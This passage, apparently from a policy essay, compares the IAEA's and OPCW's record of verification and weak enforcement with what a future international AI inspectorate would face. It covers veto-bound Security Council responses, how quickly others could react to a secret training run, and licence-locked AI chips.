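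A government that has already made up its mind may also disbelieve inspectors who correctly report finding nothing. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded later that month, and its own search teams found no revived programme either.

### Violations that nobody stopped

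Wasil draws on a 2024 study in which he and his colleagues compared five international security agreements. He concludes that bodies such as the IAEA and OPCW provide valuable facts, while enforcement depends on powerful states. Al Ramiah and colleagues also treat verification and enforcement as separate jobs, and warn that rules without enforcement get ignored.

The IAEA's Board reported Syria to the Security Council in June 2011 over the destroyed reactor, but the Council took no action. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council did impose several rounds of sanctions, which helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted tighter limits and extensive inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The deal broke down because US policy changed, and better inspections would not have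 saved it.

The position in 2026 is much worse. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. Iran has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume under an interim deal between the United States and Iran (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). On 9 September the agency's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China, which can veto any sanctions, voted against.

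Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi was still asking for access when he addressed the Council on 27 October. Iran's president had said in September that the country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. In November Iran rejected unlimited inspections while it remained under military threat, according to Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency argued that blaming Iran for the break in monitoring meant blaming the victim.

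The bombing also left the inspectors knowing much less. The agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, is for 13 June 2025, the day the war began. It can no longer establish the uranium's quantity, condition or location (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026)). This counts against plans that rely on force to back up inspections, including MIRI's draft treaty and the deterrence strategy of Hendrycks and his co-authors. An attack on a data centre might well stop a training run, but the country would then have strong reason to hide its remaining chips and keep inspectors away from them.

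The OPCW has had the same trouble with enforcement. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the OPCW supervised the removal and destruction of the stocks Syria declared. Investigators later found that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's privileges, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

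Russia itself has been even harder to deal with. The US government concluded in 2024 that Russia's army had used chemical weapons on Ukrainian soldiers. Russia had lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council, and the United States imposed sanctions, but as of November 2024 Wasil found no official OPCW investigation into the alleged violations. Any member of the convention can demand a challenge inspection of another member on as little as 12 hours' notice, and that member has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

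### How quickly others would have to respond

An AI inspectorate would probably face the same vetoes and have less time. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within about a month. Monthly checks would catch a 100-day training run within its first month, leaving governments about ten weeks to agree on a response. The Security Council took ten months after the Board's 2006 vote to impose its first sanctions on Iran.

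The time available to react to cheating may also shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to stop frontier development while the supply of computing power keeps growing. The more computing power a cheating country has, the sooner its secret project catches up with the most advanced AI built before the pause, and the less time the other country has to react. In one example, both countries have enough reason to keep the agreement for just under 19 months. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the result suggests an agreement would last longer if it also limited the production of new chips, as MIRI's drafters propose for factories that inspectors can't monitor.

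Unlike uranium, AI chips could be built to stop working unless a regulator regularly renews their licence, so the regulator could halt a suspicious project by withholding renewal. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such step, to prevent abuse. But if the United States and China both had to approve each renewal, either could shut down the other's data centres by doing nothing. Neither is likely to accept that risk for chips its banks, hospitals and armed forces depend on.
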